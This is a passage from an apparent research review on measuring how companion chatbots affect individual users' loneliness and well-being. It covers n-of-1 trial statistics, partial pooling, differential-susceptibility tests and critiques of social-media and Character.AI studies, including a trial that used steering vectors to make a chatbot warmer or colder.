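Suppose the four differences are +0.5, −0.2, +0.4 and +0.1 SD, where a positive number means the person was lonelier with the chatbot. The mean is 0.2. The differences have a standard deviation of 0.316, so the standard error of the mean is 0.316/√4, or 0.158. With only four differences, the 95% interval extends 3.18 standard errors each way instead of the usual 1.96, so it runs from about −0.30 to 0.70. Because this interval includes zero, the person still doesn't know after eight weeks whether the chatbot makes them more or less lonely.

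A simpler test, based on the coin flips, gives the same conclusion. The four flips could have come out in 16 ways, and if the chatbot has no effect, a different flip would only have reversed the sign of that pair's difference. Six of the 16 arrangements give a mean difference at least 0.2 away from zero, so p = 6/16, or 0.375. Even four large differences in the same direction would give p = 2/16, or 0.125. To detect an effect of 0.2 SD reliably, this person would need at least 20 pairs, which would take at least 40 weeks.

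Data from other people can help. Partial pooling combines one person's result with the average for everyone, giving more weight to whichever is more informative. Suppose the average effect in the population is 0.05 SD and the true effects vary around it with an SD of 0.2. The weight on the person's own result is the variance of the true effects divided by that variance plus the squared standard error:

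0.2²/(0.2² + 0.158²) = 0.04/0.065 = 0.62

The pooled estimate is therefore 0.05 + 0.62 × (0.20 − 0.05), or about 0.14 SD. Its 95% interval runs from about −0.10 to 0.39, which is slightly too narrow because it treats the standard error as known. The probability that the chatbot makes this person lonelier is now about 87%, though perhaps only a little lonelier. After 20 pairs, the weight on the person's own result would be 0.89, and other people's results would barely affect the estimate.

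Researchers can estimate the population figures by running the same trial with many people and analysing the results together. *Comparison of Bayesian Networks, G-estimation and linear models* describes this as an established use of n-of-1 trials. The estimated effects will vary between people partly because the true effects differ and partly because of noise. If the estimates have an SD of 0.255 and the typical standard error is 0.158, the SD of the true effects is √(0.255² − 0.158²), or 0.2. Researchers can't do this subtraction with only one pair of weeks per person, because they can't see how much the difference between paired weeks varies within the same person.

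Such a series also estimates the average effect with relatively few participants. *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis* explains that a trial in which everyone receives both treatments needs, in theory, half as many participants as an ordinary trial to reach the same precision. It usually needs fewer than half as many, because one person's scores tend to vary less than scores from different people.

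### Why companion-style use is hard to switch on and off

A week without a chatbot is informative only if the effect of the previous week's chatting has worn off. Suppose a week of chatting raises loneliness by 0.4 SD, and half of the increase remains a week later. If the person stops using the chatbot the next week, that week will look only 0.2 SD better. *Comparison of Aggregated N-of-1 Trials with Parallel and Crossover Randomized Controlled Trials* notes that this carryover can hide real effects.

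The usual remedy for carryover is a washout, a gap without treatment before the next period begins. Researchers can also keep the periods back to back and ignore the first few days of ratings in each. But *Bayesian Models for N-of-1 Trials* points out that they must then assume how long the carryover lasts, which they can't test, and that a single trial with few switches contains little information about it. For chatbots, the carryover could last weeks, since in the deactivation trial by Zhao and colleagues, the difference in loneliness was still there two weeks after the break ended.

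Slow effects are a bigger problem. It may take months for a friendship to lapse or for an attachment to a chatbot to form. *From days to months*, a 100-day diary study of 479 adolescents, reports that the effect of social media on stress accumulates. If the same is true of chatbots, a trial with alternating weeks would measure the effect of the first week four times and miss what happens in the sixth month.

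Attached users may also grieve for the chatbot in the weeks without it, as they may in trials where people stop using it. The chatbot would then look helpful even if it mainly relieved distress that its own absence caused. People who have just started using one may not react this way. De Freitas summarises a follow-up done four weeks after the trial that compared Replika with word games. The word games had proved more habit-forming. But the participants had used Replika because researchers asked them to, so they differ from someone who has confided in it for a year.

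Finally, participants know which weeks they are using the chatbot, so the trial can't use blinding, which *Exploring human biology with N-of-1 clinical trials* lists among the standard protections. Anyone who expects AI to isolate them may rate the chatbot weeks as lonelier for that reason alone.

Comparing two versions of the same chatbot, one warmer than the other, would avoid some of these problems. Participants would not have to go without the chatbot, and they need not know which version they have, though they might guess from the tone. Researchers should choose outcomes that change quickly, such as mood at bedtime or whether the person spoke to anyone that day. A developer could learn from such a trial how the chatbot should talk to a particular user, but not whether that user would be better off without it.

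### Randomising moments, or randomising nothing

A micro-randomised trial makes many small random choices rather than a few large ones. For example, whenever a user starts a late-night conversation, the software could decide at random whether to suggest messaging a friend, then ask the next morning whether the user contacted anybody. Over 60 such nights, the user would get the suggestion on about 30. Researchers usually pool hundreds of people to estimate the average effect of a suggestion and to see whether it works better in some circumstances, such as before midnight. This method can measure the effect of one chatbot behaviour over the next few hours, but not whether months of using the chatbot make someone lonelier.

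In experience sampling, researchers ask people several times a day how they feel and what they have been doing, as *Bidirectional Associations of Adolescents’ Momentary Social Media Use and Negative Emotions* describes, and then compare the same person at different moments. This removes differences between people, such as age or personality, but because nothing is randomly assigned, differences between one person's good and bad days remain.

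In companion-style use, those differences can make a helpful chatbot look harmful. Suppose a woman's loneliness is 3 out of 10 on ordinary evenings and 6 on bad ones, and she opens the chatbot only on bad evenings, when it lowers her loneliness from 6 to 5. She reports 5 on evenings when she chats and 3 on evenings when she doesn't, so the chatbot seems to raise her loneliness by 2 points when it actually lowers it by 1. Asking her more often would not fix this, but flipping a coin on each bad evening to decide whether she uses the chatbot would.

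### Estimates for individual adolescents on social media

The largest body of person-by-person research is on social media and uses experience sampling or diaries. In *The effect of social media on well-being differs from adolescent to adolescent*, Beyens, Pouwels and colleagues (2020) asked 63 Dutch adolescents six times a day for a week how happy they felt. On average, the adolescents felt neither better nor worse after passive use, such as reading other people's posts, but individuals differed greatly.

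A larger study by the same team, *Social Media Use and Adolescents’ Well-Being*, followed 387 adolescents for three weeks and sorted them by how they responded to three kinds of social media use. *Diverse platforms, diverse effects* (2026) tracked three outcomes over 100 days: well-being, self-esteem and closeness to friends.

| Study | People | Answers | Worse | Better | Little or no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
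| Beyens and colleagues | 63 | 2,155 | 10% | 46% | 44% |
| *Social Media Use and Adolescents’ Well-Being* | 387 | 34,930 | 28% | 26% | 45% |
| *Diverse platforms, diverse effects* | 479 | 44,211 | 60% on all three outcomes | not given | not given |

In the last study, a further 13.6% had mixed results, with social media seeming to help on one outcome and harm on another.

The share harmed rises from 10% to 60% down the table. The studies differ in their outcomes, time spans and categories, so the figures aren't directly comparable. The figures are also all associations, because no one randomised the adolescents' social media use. An adolescent who scrolls more after a row with a friend could appear among the harmed even if the scrolling did no harm.

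### What the counts can't show

Noise could have produced much of the first row. The 63 adolescents gave about 34 answers each, and Beyens and colleagues counted anyone with a correlation above 0.10 as better off and anyone below −0.10 as worse off. A correlation based on 34 answers has a standard error of about 0.17. If every adolescent had the same true correlation of 0.085, and researchers estimated each person's correlation separately, about 47% would seem better off and 14% worse off, close to the published 46% and 10%.

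A formal test for differences is more informative than these counts. Beyens and colleagues tested whether their models fitted better when the association could differ between adolescents. Two of the six clearly did, including the one that produced the 46% and 10% figures. The association may therefore really differ between adolescents, but the percentages don't show how large or common the differences are.

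Johannes, Masur and colleagues (2024), in *How should we investigate variation*, object to counting people by their estimated associations because such counts describe the sample, whereas researchers usually want to know about the population. They recommend a heterogeneity interval, which is the average effect plus or minus 1.96 times the SD of the true effects and contains the true effects of 95% of people. Using Beyens and colleagues' estimates for passive Instagram use, they calculate an interval from −0.41 to 0.53 points on a seven-point happiness scale. Hardly anyone in the population would have an effect as large as one full point.

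For the invented chatbot users above, with an average effect of 0.05 SD and true effects that vary by 0.2 SD, the interval would run from −0.34 to 0.44. The same example shows how counting goes wrong. Suppose each person has completed four pairs of weeks, and researchers want to know how many people become lonelier by more than 0.3 SD.

| What they count | Share above 0.3 SD |
|---|---|
| True effects, which nobody can see | 11% |
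| Separate estimate for each person | 16% |
| Partially pooled estimate for each person | 6% |

Separate estimates for each person vary more than the true effects do because they include noise, and pooled estimates vary less because pooling pulls them towards the average. Pooling gives the better estimate for any one person, but researchers who want the share of people harmed should calculate it from the estimated average and SD of the true effects.

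Valkenburg, Beyens and Keijsers (2024), in *Investigating Heterogeneity in (Social) Media Effects*, reply that their later work does separate real variation from noise. They decided in advance on the smallest association that would count, collected up to 126 answers per person and tested each person's association for significance. Of the 387 adolescents, 20% had a negative association between browsing and well-being and 20% had a positive one, but only 5% had a significant negative association and 3% a significant positive one. If browsing were unrelated to everyone's well-being, testing each person separately would still find significant associations in about 2.5% of people in each direction. Partial pooling should produce fewer false positives than separate tests, so the 5% probably includes some real associations.

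Valkenburg and colleagues apply the 5% to 75 million young Americans and estimate that nearly four million may be harmed. This goes well beyond the data because it assumes that the associations are effects, that Dutch pupils are representative of young Americans, and that the same adolescents would still be affected later.

*Changing or stable* (Pouwels, Beyens and colleagues, 2024) tested this last assumption by repeating the three-week study with 297 of the adolescents six months later. Each adolescent's average well-being was fairly stable, with a correlation of .73 between the two rounds, but the association between their social media use and well-being correlated at only .11. The correlation was .25 for the association with self-esteem and .05 for the association with closeness to friends. Only 3% had a negative association with well-being both times, while 51% moved to a different category.

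The correlation of 0.11 is low partly because of noise. People gave about 97 answers each in the first round and 73 in the second, so even perfectly stable associations with well-being would probably have correlated at only 0.4 to 0.5. But 0.11 is much lower than that, so many of the associations seem to have really changed. A COVID lockdown between the two rounds could have changed how social media affected adolescents who were no longer seeing their friends, so the associations might be steadier in an ordinary half-year.

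### Four weeks with a warmer or colder chatbot

A December 2026 search found no n-of-1 trial of companion-style use, and no study that estimated a chatbot's effect on loneliness person by person. Fang and colleagues surveyed people repeatedly, as did *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, but each participant stayed in one condition. Kirk and colleagues came closest by randomising how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship and then classifying participants by how their feelings about it changed.

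The researchers controlled the chatbot with a steering vector, a set of numbers that shifts a model's internal activity in a chosen direction. They found it using thousands of pairs of replies in which the chatbot sought a relationship in one and avoided it in the other. Adding the vector to Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, made it joke, claim feelings and show interest in the user. Subtracting the vector made it cold and formal. The researchers set the dose by multiplying the vector by −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. They chose steering over simpler written instructions because, in tests, simulated users could talk instructed models out of their assigned style, while the steered model barely changed.

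In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults signed up to chat for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Kirk and colleagues also randomised whether people discussed personal and emotional matters or UK politics, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. About 400 people received each dose, and 91% of those who began the chats finished the month. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had a single session and answered questions again a month later.

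The main comparison is between the two positive doses and the two negative ones.

| Outcome | Relationship-seeking minus relationship-avoiding |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was (0–100) | +7.4 |
| Sadness that the week's chats were over (0–100) | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future (0–100) | +5.8 |
| Emotional health | 0.00 SD (−0.05 to 0.05) |
| Social health | 0.04 SD (−0.02 to 0.10) |

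People found the warmer chatbot 11 points more engaging in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging in the twentieth. Yet sadness at the end of each week's chats increased over the month, and increased faster with the warmer versions. When the study ended, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to their AI. They were twice as likely to do so as people in a single-session trial, though participants had not been randomised between the two trials.

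Engagement, attachment and the wish for future AI companionship all peaked at a dose of 0.5 and were lower at warmer settings. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the median model released in 2025 corresponded to a dose of 0.28, which is closer to that peak than to the neutral setting.

The warmer versions had no detectable effect on emotional health, which combines general well-being, depression and anxiety, or on social health, which mainly combines loneliness and social connectedness. The intervals make it unlikely that they changed either by more than about 0.1 SD on average. But the study compared two ways for a chatbot to behave and had no randomised group that went without one, so both could have helped or harmed people equally.

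The subject of conversation did make a small difference. People who discussed emotional matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics (−0.06 SD). Compared with people who had only one session, those who discussed politics did better and those who discussed their feelings did about the same. Kirk and colleagues suspect that people who discussed their feelings missed out on a benefit rather than being directly harmed, although the comparison with single-session participants is again between people in separate trials.

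### Four profiles from two slopes

Kirk and colleagues next estimated two slopes, or rates of change, for each participant. "Liking" came from daily ratings of how likeable and engaging the chatbot was, and "wanting" came from the weekly question about sadness that the chats were over. They sorted people by whether each measure rose or fell over time, and described the 23% whose liking fell while their wanting rose as showing signs of dependency.

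Sorting people by the signs of their slopes can fill all four categories even if nobody changes. Suppose 1,000 people have constant liking and wanting, but their ratings fluctuate at random. If researchers fit a line to each person's ratings, about half of the liking slopes will be negative and about half of the wanting slopes will be positive by chance. If the errors in the two slopes are unrelated, about 250 people will have both and will appear to be developing a dependency.

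Kirk and colleagues used partial pooling, which reduces this problem by shrinking the differences between people's slopes, but a slope just above zero still counts the same as a steep one. Each person's wanting slope is also based on at most four ratings. Sadness rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, so a single answer could decide someone's category.

The published shares also show no more dependency than chance would produce. Wanting rose for 68% of people and liking fell for 41%, so if the two slopes were unrelated, 28% of people (0.68 × 0.41) would fit the dependency profile.

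| Profile | Liking | Wanting | Share found | Share if slopes were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Up | Up | 45% | 40% |
| Dependency | Down | Up | 23% | 28% |
| Satiation | Up | Down | 14% | 19% |
| Disengagement | Down | Down | 18% | 13% |

So the 23% is not an estimate of how many people become dependent on a chatbot.

### Number needed to harm

The comparison between randomised groups is better evidence, because noise should put people into the wrong profile about equally often in each group. Kirk and colleagues express it as a number needed to harm, which is 1 divided by the difference in risk between the exposed group and the comparison group. The number was 23 for relationship-seeking versions compared with relationship-avoiding ones. Together with the published odds ratio of 1.28, this implies that the dependency profile occurred in roughly 25% of people with relationship-seeking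 versions and 21% of people with relationship-avoiding ones.

| Comparison | Number needed to harm | One-sided p | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relationship-seeking or relationship-avoiding | 23 | 0.025 | 0.05 |
| Emotional or political conversations | 23 | 0.015 | 0.03 |
| Both together (warm and emotional, or cold and political) | 11 | 0.002 | 0.004 |

The tests were one-sided, for an increase in the dependency profile only. The usual two-sided tests would double the p-values, and only the last comparison would then remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for three tests. Judging by its p-value, the estimate of 11 has a 95% interval of about 7 to 35. The interval for the first estimate of 23 starts at about 12 and has no upper limit, because the data are only just compatible with no increase.

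"Harm" here means only that someone has the dependency profile. Kirk and colleagues found no corresponding loss of emotional or social health from the warmer versions, so the estimate does not show that a warm chatbot damages the well-being of one user in 23.

The number is also a net figure, like the difference in loneliness rates in the first section. By the limits given there, the warmer versions could have moved between 4% and 25% of people into the profile.

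A number needed to harm of 23 could arise even if the chatbot affected everyone equally, so it doesn't show that one person in 23 is especially vulnerable. If warmth lowered everybody's liking slope by the same small amount, people whose slopes were just above zero would cross into a different profile, and everyone else would stay in the same one.

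## Testing whether some people are more affected for better and for worse

Someone who reacts badly to a cold or manipulative chatbot may also gain more than others from a kind one. Developmental psychologists have argued about this possibility since the 1990s, mostly in connection with parenting, and have developed statistical tests for it. People who write about "vulnerable users" usually assume instead that a chatbot's harms fall on one kind of person, who mainly needs protection.

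### Three hypotheses

Diathesis-stress is the oldest of the three hypotheses and comes from psychiatry, where a diathesis is a predisposition to illness. It holds that bad conditions hurt some people more than others, but that these people do about as well as everyone else in good conditions.

Vantage sensitivity means that some people gain more than others from good conditions but do no worse than others in bad ones. The paper *Vantage sensitivity* applies this idea to psychological treatment and calls people who gain little from the same help "vantage-resistant".

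Differential susceptibility is the hypothesis that the people most hurt by bad conditions are also the most helped by good ones. In *Beyond diathesis stress* (2009), Jay Belsky and Michael Pluess reviewed research on temperament, physiology and genes, and argued that several supposed vulnerability factors also make people more responsive to good conditions.

Their reasoning is evolutionary. A child strongly shaped by early experience will be well prepared for adult life if the world stays the same, but badly prepared if it changes. Since nobody can know which will happen, natural selection may have made some children more malleable than others as a hedge. Zhang and Belsky, in *Three phases of Gene × Environment interaction research*, add that it is hard to see why selection would preserve genes that only made people easier to harm. This is a reason to look for differential susceptibility,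 but it doesn't show that any particular trait works this way.

Media researchers use "susceptibility" more broadly. In *The Differential Susceptibility to Media Effects Model*, Valkenburg and Peter (2013) apply it to any moderator of a medium's effects. They distinguish dispositional susceptibility (such as temperament, gender or mood), developmental susceptibility (such as a child's level of understanding) and social susceptibility (such as the norms of family and friends). In this sense, a teenager who is more affected by violent films than other teenagers are is susceptible, whether or not good films also affect that teenager more.

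The narrower meaning also appears in media research. CcaM, a research centre in Amsterdam, describes work by Piotrowski and Valkenburg that compares most children to dandelions because they cope with almost any media content. The work compares a minority to orchids because harmful content hurts them more and healthy content helps them more.

### Where the lines cross

The usual test starts from the interaction model described earlier, with the quality of people's conditions in place of the chatbot:

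Y = b0 + b1X + b2Z + b3XZ

Y is the outcome, scored so that higher is better. X is the quality of conditions, in SDs above or below average. Z is the trait, here 1 for people who have it and 0 for everyone else. The gap between the two groups is b2 + b3X, which is zero at X = −b2/b3, where the groups' lines cross.

If b2 is −0.1 and b3 is 0.4, the lines cross at 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. Researchers usually consider conditions from −2 to 2, so the lines cross near the middle of that range. People with the trait do worse than others in conditions below 0.25 and better in conditions above it, as differential susceptibility predicts. Changing b2 while keeping b3 at 0.4 produces the other two patterns.

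| Hypothesis | b2 | Lines cross at | Gap in the worst conditions (−2) | Gap in the best conditions (+2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diathesis-stress | −0.8 | 2 | −1.6 | 0 |
| Differential susceptibility | −0.1 | 0.25 | −0.9 | +0.7 |
| Vantage sensitivity | +0.8 | −2 | 0 | +1.6 |

The interaction is the same in every row, so researchers can't tell which hypothesis is right from a significant interaction alone. They also need b2, the gap in average conditions. Zhang and Belsky point out that if researchers choose a trait because it predicts bad outcomes, b2 will be large compared with b3, and the result will probably look like diathesis-stress.

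### Regions of significance and other criteria

Early studies judged the crossing by looking at a graph. Roisman, Newman and colleagues (2012), in *Distinguishing differential susceptibility from diathesis–stress*, proposed stricter criteria, which many later studies adopted:

- The interaction is significant after correction for the number of tests.
- The gap between the groups is significant at both −2 and +2 SD, in opposite directions. The values of X where the gap is significant are the regions of significance.
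- Between 40% and 60% of the area between the two lines lies on the good side of the crossing. This share is the proportion of interaction.
- At least 16% of the people studied live in conditions better than the crossing.
- The interaction does not arise merely because the effect of conditions follows a curve.

Suppose a study has 400 people, half of them with the trait, and their outcomes vary around the lines with an SD of 1. The standard errors of b2 and b3 are then about 0.1 each. If b2 is −0.1 and b3 is 0.4, the gap is −0.9 in the worst conditions (X = −2) and +0.7 in the best (X = 2). Each gap has a standard error of √(0.1² + 2² × 0.1²), or 0.22, so both are significant. The regions of significance cover all values of X below about −0.26 and above about 0.91.

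With only 100 people, the standard errors double. If the estimates stay the same, the interaction is still just significant, and so is the gap in the worst conditions. But the gap of +0.7 in the best conditions has a standard error of 0.45 and is not significant. The researchers would report diathesis-stress, even though the lines are the same as before.

*Statistical Tests of Differential Susceptibility* (Del Giudice, 2017) used six million simulated samples to test how often the criteria give the right answer. When the lines crossed exactly in the middle and the interaction explained 1% of the variation in outcomes, it took about 600 people to detect the interaction 80% of the time. It took 900 to also find significant gaps at both ends, and 3,100 to meet the 40–60% criterion as well. Most published studies had between 200 and 700 people, which makes it easy to mistake differential susceptibility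 for one of the other patterns.

The 40–60% criterion is also too narrow. In the example above, the proportion of interaction is 1.75²/(1.75² + 2.25²), or 38%, so the example fails the criterion even though 40% of people live in conditions better than the crossing. A larger study would make this failure more certain. In *The Evolution of Interaction Shape in Differential Susceptibility* (2017), Del Giudice argues that evolutionary theory should lead researchers to expect such lopsided crossings, shifted towards the diathesis-stress pattern. He recommends widening the criterion to 20–80%.

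Widaman and colleagues instead estimate a 95% interval for the crossing and check whether that interval lies within the observed range of conditions. In the example with 100 people, the interval runs from about −0.8 to 1.3, which supports differential susceptibility, whereas the regions of significance supported diathesis-stress in the same data.

The answer can also depend on which outcome is measured. Roisman and colleagues reanalysed a large American study of whether a mother's sensitivity to her child's needs matters more for children with a difficult temperament. Teachers' reports of academic and social skills mostly fitted differential susceptibility, but mothers' reports of social skills and objective tests of academic skills fitted diathesis-stress better.

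### Varying the chatbot's behaviour

A trial that compares a chatbot with no chatbot can't separate the three hypotheses. Suppose a supportive chatbot improves well-being by 0.4 SD in people with some trait and by 0.1 SD in everyone else. Both vantage sensitivity and differential susceptibility predict this result. If the chatbot is harmful and well-being falls more in people with the trait, the result fits both diathesis-stress and differential susceptibility. Del Giudice warns that any study covering only good or only bad conditions can make differential susceptibility look like one of the other two hypotheses.

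Researchers therefore have to vary how the chatbot behaves, from harmful to supportive, and randomly assign people to the versions. They can't rely on ordinary chat logs, because a chatbot's replies depend on what the user writes. A distressed user may get worse or more careful replies than a cheerful one. Another problem is that, in Valkenburg and Peter's model, the traits that change a medium's effects also influence who uses it and how.

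Kirk and colleagues randomised five degrees of relationship-seeking, but these don't form a scale from bad to good, because a very warm chatbot might comfort people or make them dependent. A better scale would use behaviour that researchers have reason to think good or bad before the trial starts. A harmful version might encourage users to brood over a grievance, a neutral one might answer politely and briefly, and a supportive one might listen and then help the user contact a friend. The harmful version would have to be mild for ethical reasons, which would make harm harder to detect and could make differential susceptibility look like vantage sensitivity.

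The neutral version matters because the crossing test shows which group ends up better off, while a designer needs to know which group gains or loses more, and these can be different groups. In all three rows of the earlier table, people with the trait lose 0.8 SD more than others when conditions go from average to worst, and gain 0.8 SD more when they go from average to best. These two differences must be equal because the equation uses straight lines.

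The crossing point is especially misleading when the trait is baseline loneliness. Loneliness scores a year apart correlate at about .73, so if the outcome is later loneliness, reversed so that higher is better, b2 would be about −0.73. With an interaction of 0.2, the lines cross at 0.73/0.2 = 3.65, far outside the usual range, and the result looks like diathesis-stress. If the researchers analyse the change in loneliness instead, b2 becomes +0.27, because very lonely people tend to drift back towards the average. The lines then cross at −1.35, and the same data look like vantage sensitivity.

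Comparing each version with the neutral one avoids this problem. The invented figures below show what each hypothesis predicts, in SDs of well-being relative to the neutral version.

| Hypothesis | Sensitive people, harmful version | Sensitive people, supportive version | Others, harmful version | Others, supportive version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diathesis-stress | −0.4 | +0.1 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| Vantage sensitivity | −0.1 | +0.4 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
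| Differential susceptibility | −0.4 | +0.4 | −0.1 | +0.1 |

The trial supports differential susceptibility only if it shows that sensitive people both lose more from the harmful version and gain more from the supportive one than other people do. If each difference is really 0.2 SD and half the participants are sensitive, the trial needs about 6,300 people for an 80% chance of detecting both differences, before any adjustment for starting scores. The two criteria based on percentages don't help here. Del Giudice notes that they make sense only outside experiments, since in a trial the researchers decide which conditions people get.

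### Genes that failed to replicate

The most serious criticism of differential susceptibility concerns the genes that were once its best-known evidence. In 2003, Caspi and colleagues reported that stressful events were more likely to lead to depression in people with a short version of the serotonin transporter gene. In *Vulnerability genes or plasticity genes?* (2009), Belsky, Jonassaint and colleagues proposed that such genes might also make people more responsive to good conditions.

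*Differential susceptibility to effects of maternal sensitivity?* (Belsky, Newman and colleagues, 2014) later tested the idea, with less encouraging results, in 695 American children whose mothers had been filmed with them in their first three years. The researchers examined 12 genetic markers and six outcomes, such as social competence and behaviour problems, in 78 tests. Nine interactions had p-values below 0.05, when about four would be expected by chance. Five survived correction, all involving a single gene that they had not counted among their strongest candidates. Only three of the five met the criteria for differential susceptibility, and none of the five survived when the analysis included only White children.

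Pooled studies disagree about whether the serotonin gene changes the effect of stress. *The serotonin theory of depression*, a review of earlier reviews, lists two such studies from 2018. An odds ratio of 1 would mean that the gene made no difference to the effect of stress.

| Pooled analysis | People | Odds ratio for the interaction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culverhouse and colleagues | 21,135 | 1.05 | 0.91 to 1.21 |
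| Bleys and colleagues | 51,449 | 1.18 | 1.09 to 1.28 |

The intervals overlap, so the results are compatible with a small interaction, but a gene with so small an effect would barely help predict how one person will react. Defenders reply that many studies measured the wrong kind of stress. *Time moderates the interplay between 5-HTTLPR and stress on depression risk* pooled 22 studies and found an odds ratio of 1.43 for chronic stress and 1.01 for acute stress. The difference may be real, but it comes from comparing across studies. Even a confirmed interaction with stress would show only that carriers suffer more in bad conditions, which diathesis-stress predicts too.

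Zhang and Belsky give some evidence for the other half of the hypothesis, citing a randomised trial in which a family programme for rural African American teenagers helped carriers of the short version more than others. They also argue that many studies could not show who gains from good conditions because they covered only conditions ranging from adverse to not adverse.

Another reply is that the hypothesis never depended on single genes. *Genetic Susceptibility to the Environment Moderates the Impact of Childhood Experiences* combined many genetic variants into one score for sensitivity. People with high scores had a greater number of mild psychiatric symptoms than others if they had experienced a lot of childhood adversity, and fewer if they had experienced little. The researchers call this preliminary because the study had limited statistical power. *Early life stress enhances the association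 between residential nature exposure* cites a review of 56 studies of about 23,000 people, in which those more susceptible to stress also benefited more from social support and other protective conditions.

Replication is also a problem when studies use other traits instead of genes. *Interactions between infant characteristics and parenting factors rarely replicate across cohorts* reports one example. The general idea that some people respond more strongly to both good and bad conditions remains plausible, but it offers no reliable marker that a chatbot developer could use.

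### What a designer would do

Suppose a developer has found a trait that marks sensitive users and, as a precaution, gives them the neutral chatbot from the table instead of the supportive one. If diathesis-stress is right, these users miss out on 0.1 SD of well-being but avoid the risk of a 0.4 SD loss if the supportive chatbot sometimes turns harmful. If differential susceptibility is right, they get the same protection but miss out on 0.4 SD. The developer should then look for a way to prevent the harmful behaviour while keeping the support, and perhaps offer sensitive users more of it. If vantage sensitivity is right, sensitive users need no more protection than anyone else, but they still miss out on 0.4 SD.

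*Practitioner Review* (Assary, Krebs and Eley, 2023) discusses the same distinction in mental health care for young people. A clinician who sees a patient as sensitive, and not merely vulnerable, has reason to expect more benefit from good treatment as well as more harm from bad conditions.

None of the three hypotheses, however, implies that sensitive users need a different chatbot. In every row of the table, the supportive version is best for both groups and the harmful version is worst. Differential susceptibility means that the choice of version affects some people more. To justify separate versions on grounds of benefit, a developer would need evidence that the version that helps one group harms the other, or helps it less than an alternative does.

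## What studies of companion users have found about who fares better or worse

Most evidence about who fares better or worse with chatbots comes from surveys of people who already use them. These surveys reach people whom trials rarely recruit, such as those who have talked to the same AI character every day for a year. But these people chose whether and how to use a chatbot. If one group of users is worse off than another, the chatbot may affect that group differently, or people who were already worse off may be more likely to use chatbots the way that group does. Most published findings fit both explanations.

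### Offline social ties

*The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known study of isolated users, and is separate from the Elon University report of the same title. The researchers surveyed 1,131 Character.AI users in the United States who had used the platform for more than a month. Participants answered six questions about their well-being, including one about loneliness, and said how many relatives and friends they could talk to about private matters.

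The researchers identified companionship use in three ways. Only 11.8% of participants chose it as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51.1% described their chatbot in words such as "friend" or "partner". Among the 244 people who donated their chats, 92.9% had at least one conversation involving companionship. By all three measures, people with more companionship use reported lower well-being. The gap was 0.47 points for those who named companionship as their main reason. It was 0.22 points in models that include network size, but those models also leave out how intensively people used the chatbots.

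People with smaller social networks were more likely to name companionship as their main reason for using a chatbot, by about 3 percentage points per standard deviation in network size, and were more willing to confide in one. These results describe who uses chatbots for companionship. To learn whether chatbots affect isolated people differently, researchers need to test the interaction between companionship use and network size.

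Zhang and colleagues found no significant interaction between companionship use and the size of people's social networks, although they write in their abstract that companionship use goes with lower well-being particularly when people lack strong human support. The interaction was 0.07 when companionship use was measured by people's main reason, 0.01 by their descriptions and −0.02 by their chats. The first would mean a well-being gap of 0.29 points among people whose networks were 1 SD smaller than average, and 0.15 among those whose networks were 1 SD larger. But only about 130 people named companionship as their main reason, so the standard error is probably about 0.1. The confidence interval would then run from roughly −0.13 to 0.27, so a sizeable difference in either direction remains possible.

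A second test used intensity, a score that combines time spent, the number of chatbots and how attached people feel to them. The interaction between intensity and network size was −0.11 (p < 0.001). The table shows the well-being that the published coefficients imply, in points above or below that of a user who is average on both measures. "Light" use and "small" networks are 1 SD below average, and "heavy" use and "large" networks are 1 SD above.

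| Network | Light use | Heavy use | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | −0.86 | −0.16 | +0.70 |
| Large | +0.38 | +0.64 | +0.26 |

Heavy users reported higher well-being than light users in both rows, and the difference was larger among people with small networks.

The journal version came out in August 2026. Stanford HAI's summary, *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), reports that intense use among people with smaller networks went with poor well-being, most strongly when companionship was the main motive. The preprint's figures show the opposite for intense use in general. The journal article may rest on an analysis that combines intensity, network size and motive, which the preprint's main results do not include, but Stanford HAI gives no figures. The summary may also describe levels of well-being rather than differences in the effect.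 Isolated heavy users report below-average well-being (−0.16), but isolated light users report much lower well-being.

The preprint doesn't show that heavy use is good for isolated people either. The intensity score includes statements of pride in one's chatbot use, and people who are content with life may agree with them more readily. Network size is also not a true moderator, because participants reported it after at least a month on the platform, and the chatbot could have changed it by then.

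The same team studied that possibility in *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). They surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. At the second survey, people who were 1 SD more engaged with chatbots spent 0.14 to 0.17 SD less time with other people in person. Those who spent 1 SD less time with people had about 0.14 SD lower well-being. Multiplying the two gives an indirect association between chatbot engagement and well-being of only about −0.02 SD.

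The direction of the link is also uncertain. Only the second survey measured in-person time, and it measured engagement and well-being at the same point, so chatting may have replaced company or a lack of company may have led to more chatting. Engagement at the first survey had no significant direct association with well-being a year later.

Nearly two-thirds of the original participants were missing by then, mostly because they had left the recruitment platform. People with low well-being were more likely to return, and intensive users were less likely to. The researchers adjusted for this with a Heckman correction, which models each person's chance of returning but can't fully correct for unrecorded causes. They also did not test whether the association was stronger in some people than in others, and they left loneliness, offline support, attachment style and earlier mental health for future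 research.

### Intensity and self-disclosure

Zhang and colleagues' first survey is also the main source for the claim that intense use and self-disclosure make companionship harmful. Its coefficients don't match one of its section headings, which states that the more intense the companionship use, the lower the well-being. This table shows the change in well-being, in points, for each additional SD of intensity or of willingness to disclose personal matters.

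| Measure | Basis for counting someone as a companionship user | Companionship users | Other users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity | Main reason | −0.01 | +0.29 |
| Intensity | Own description | +0.29 | +0.28 |
| Self-disclosure | Main reason | −0.31 | +0.07 |
| Self-disclosure | Own description | −0.02 | +0.09 |

Among people who used chatbots mainly for companionship, well-being did not rise or fall with intensity of use, whereas it rose among other users. Well-being in the companionship group fell with self-disclosure, but there was almost no such pattern in the larger group who described their chatbot as a companion.

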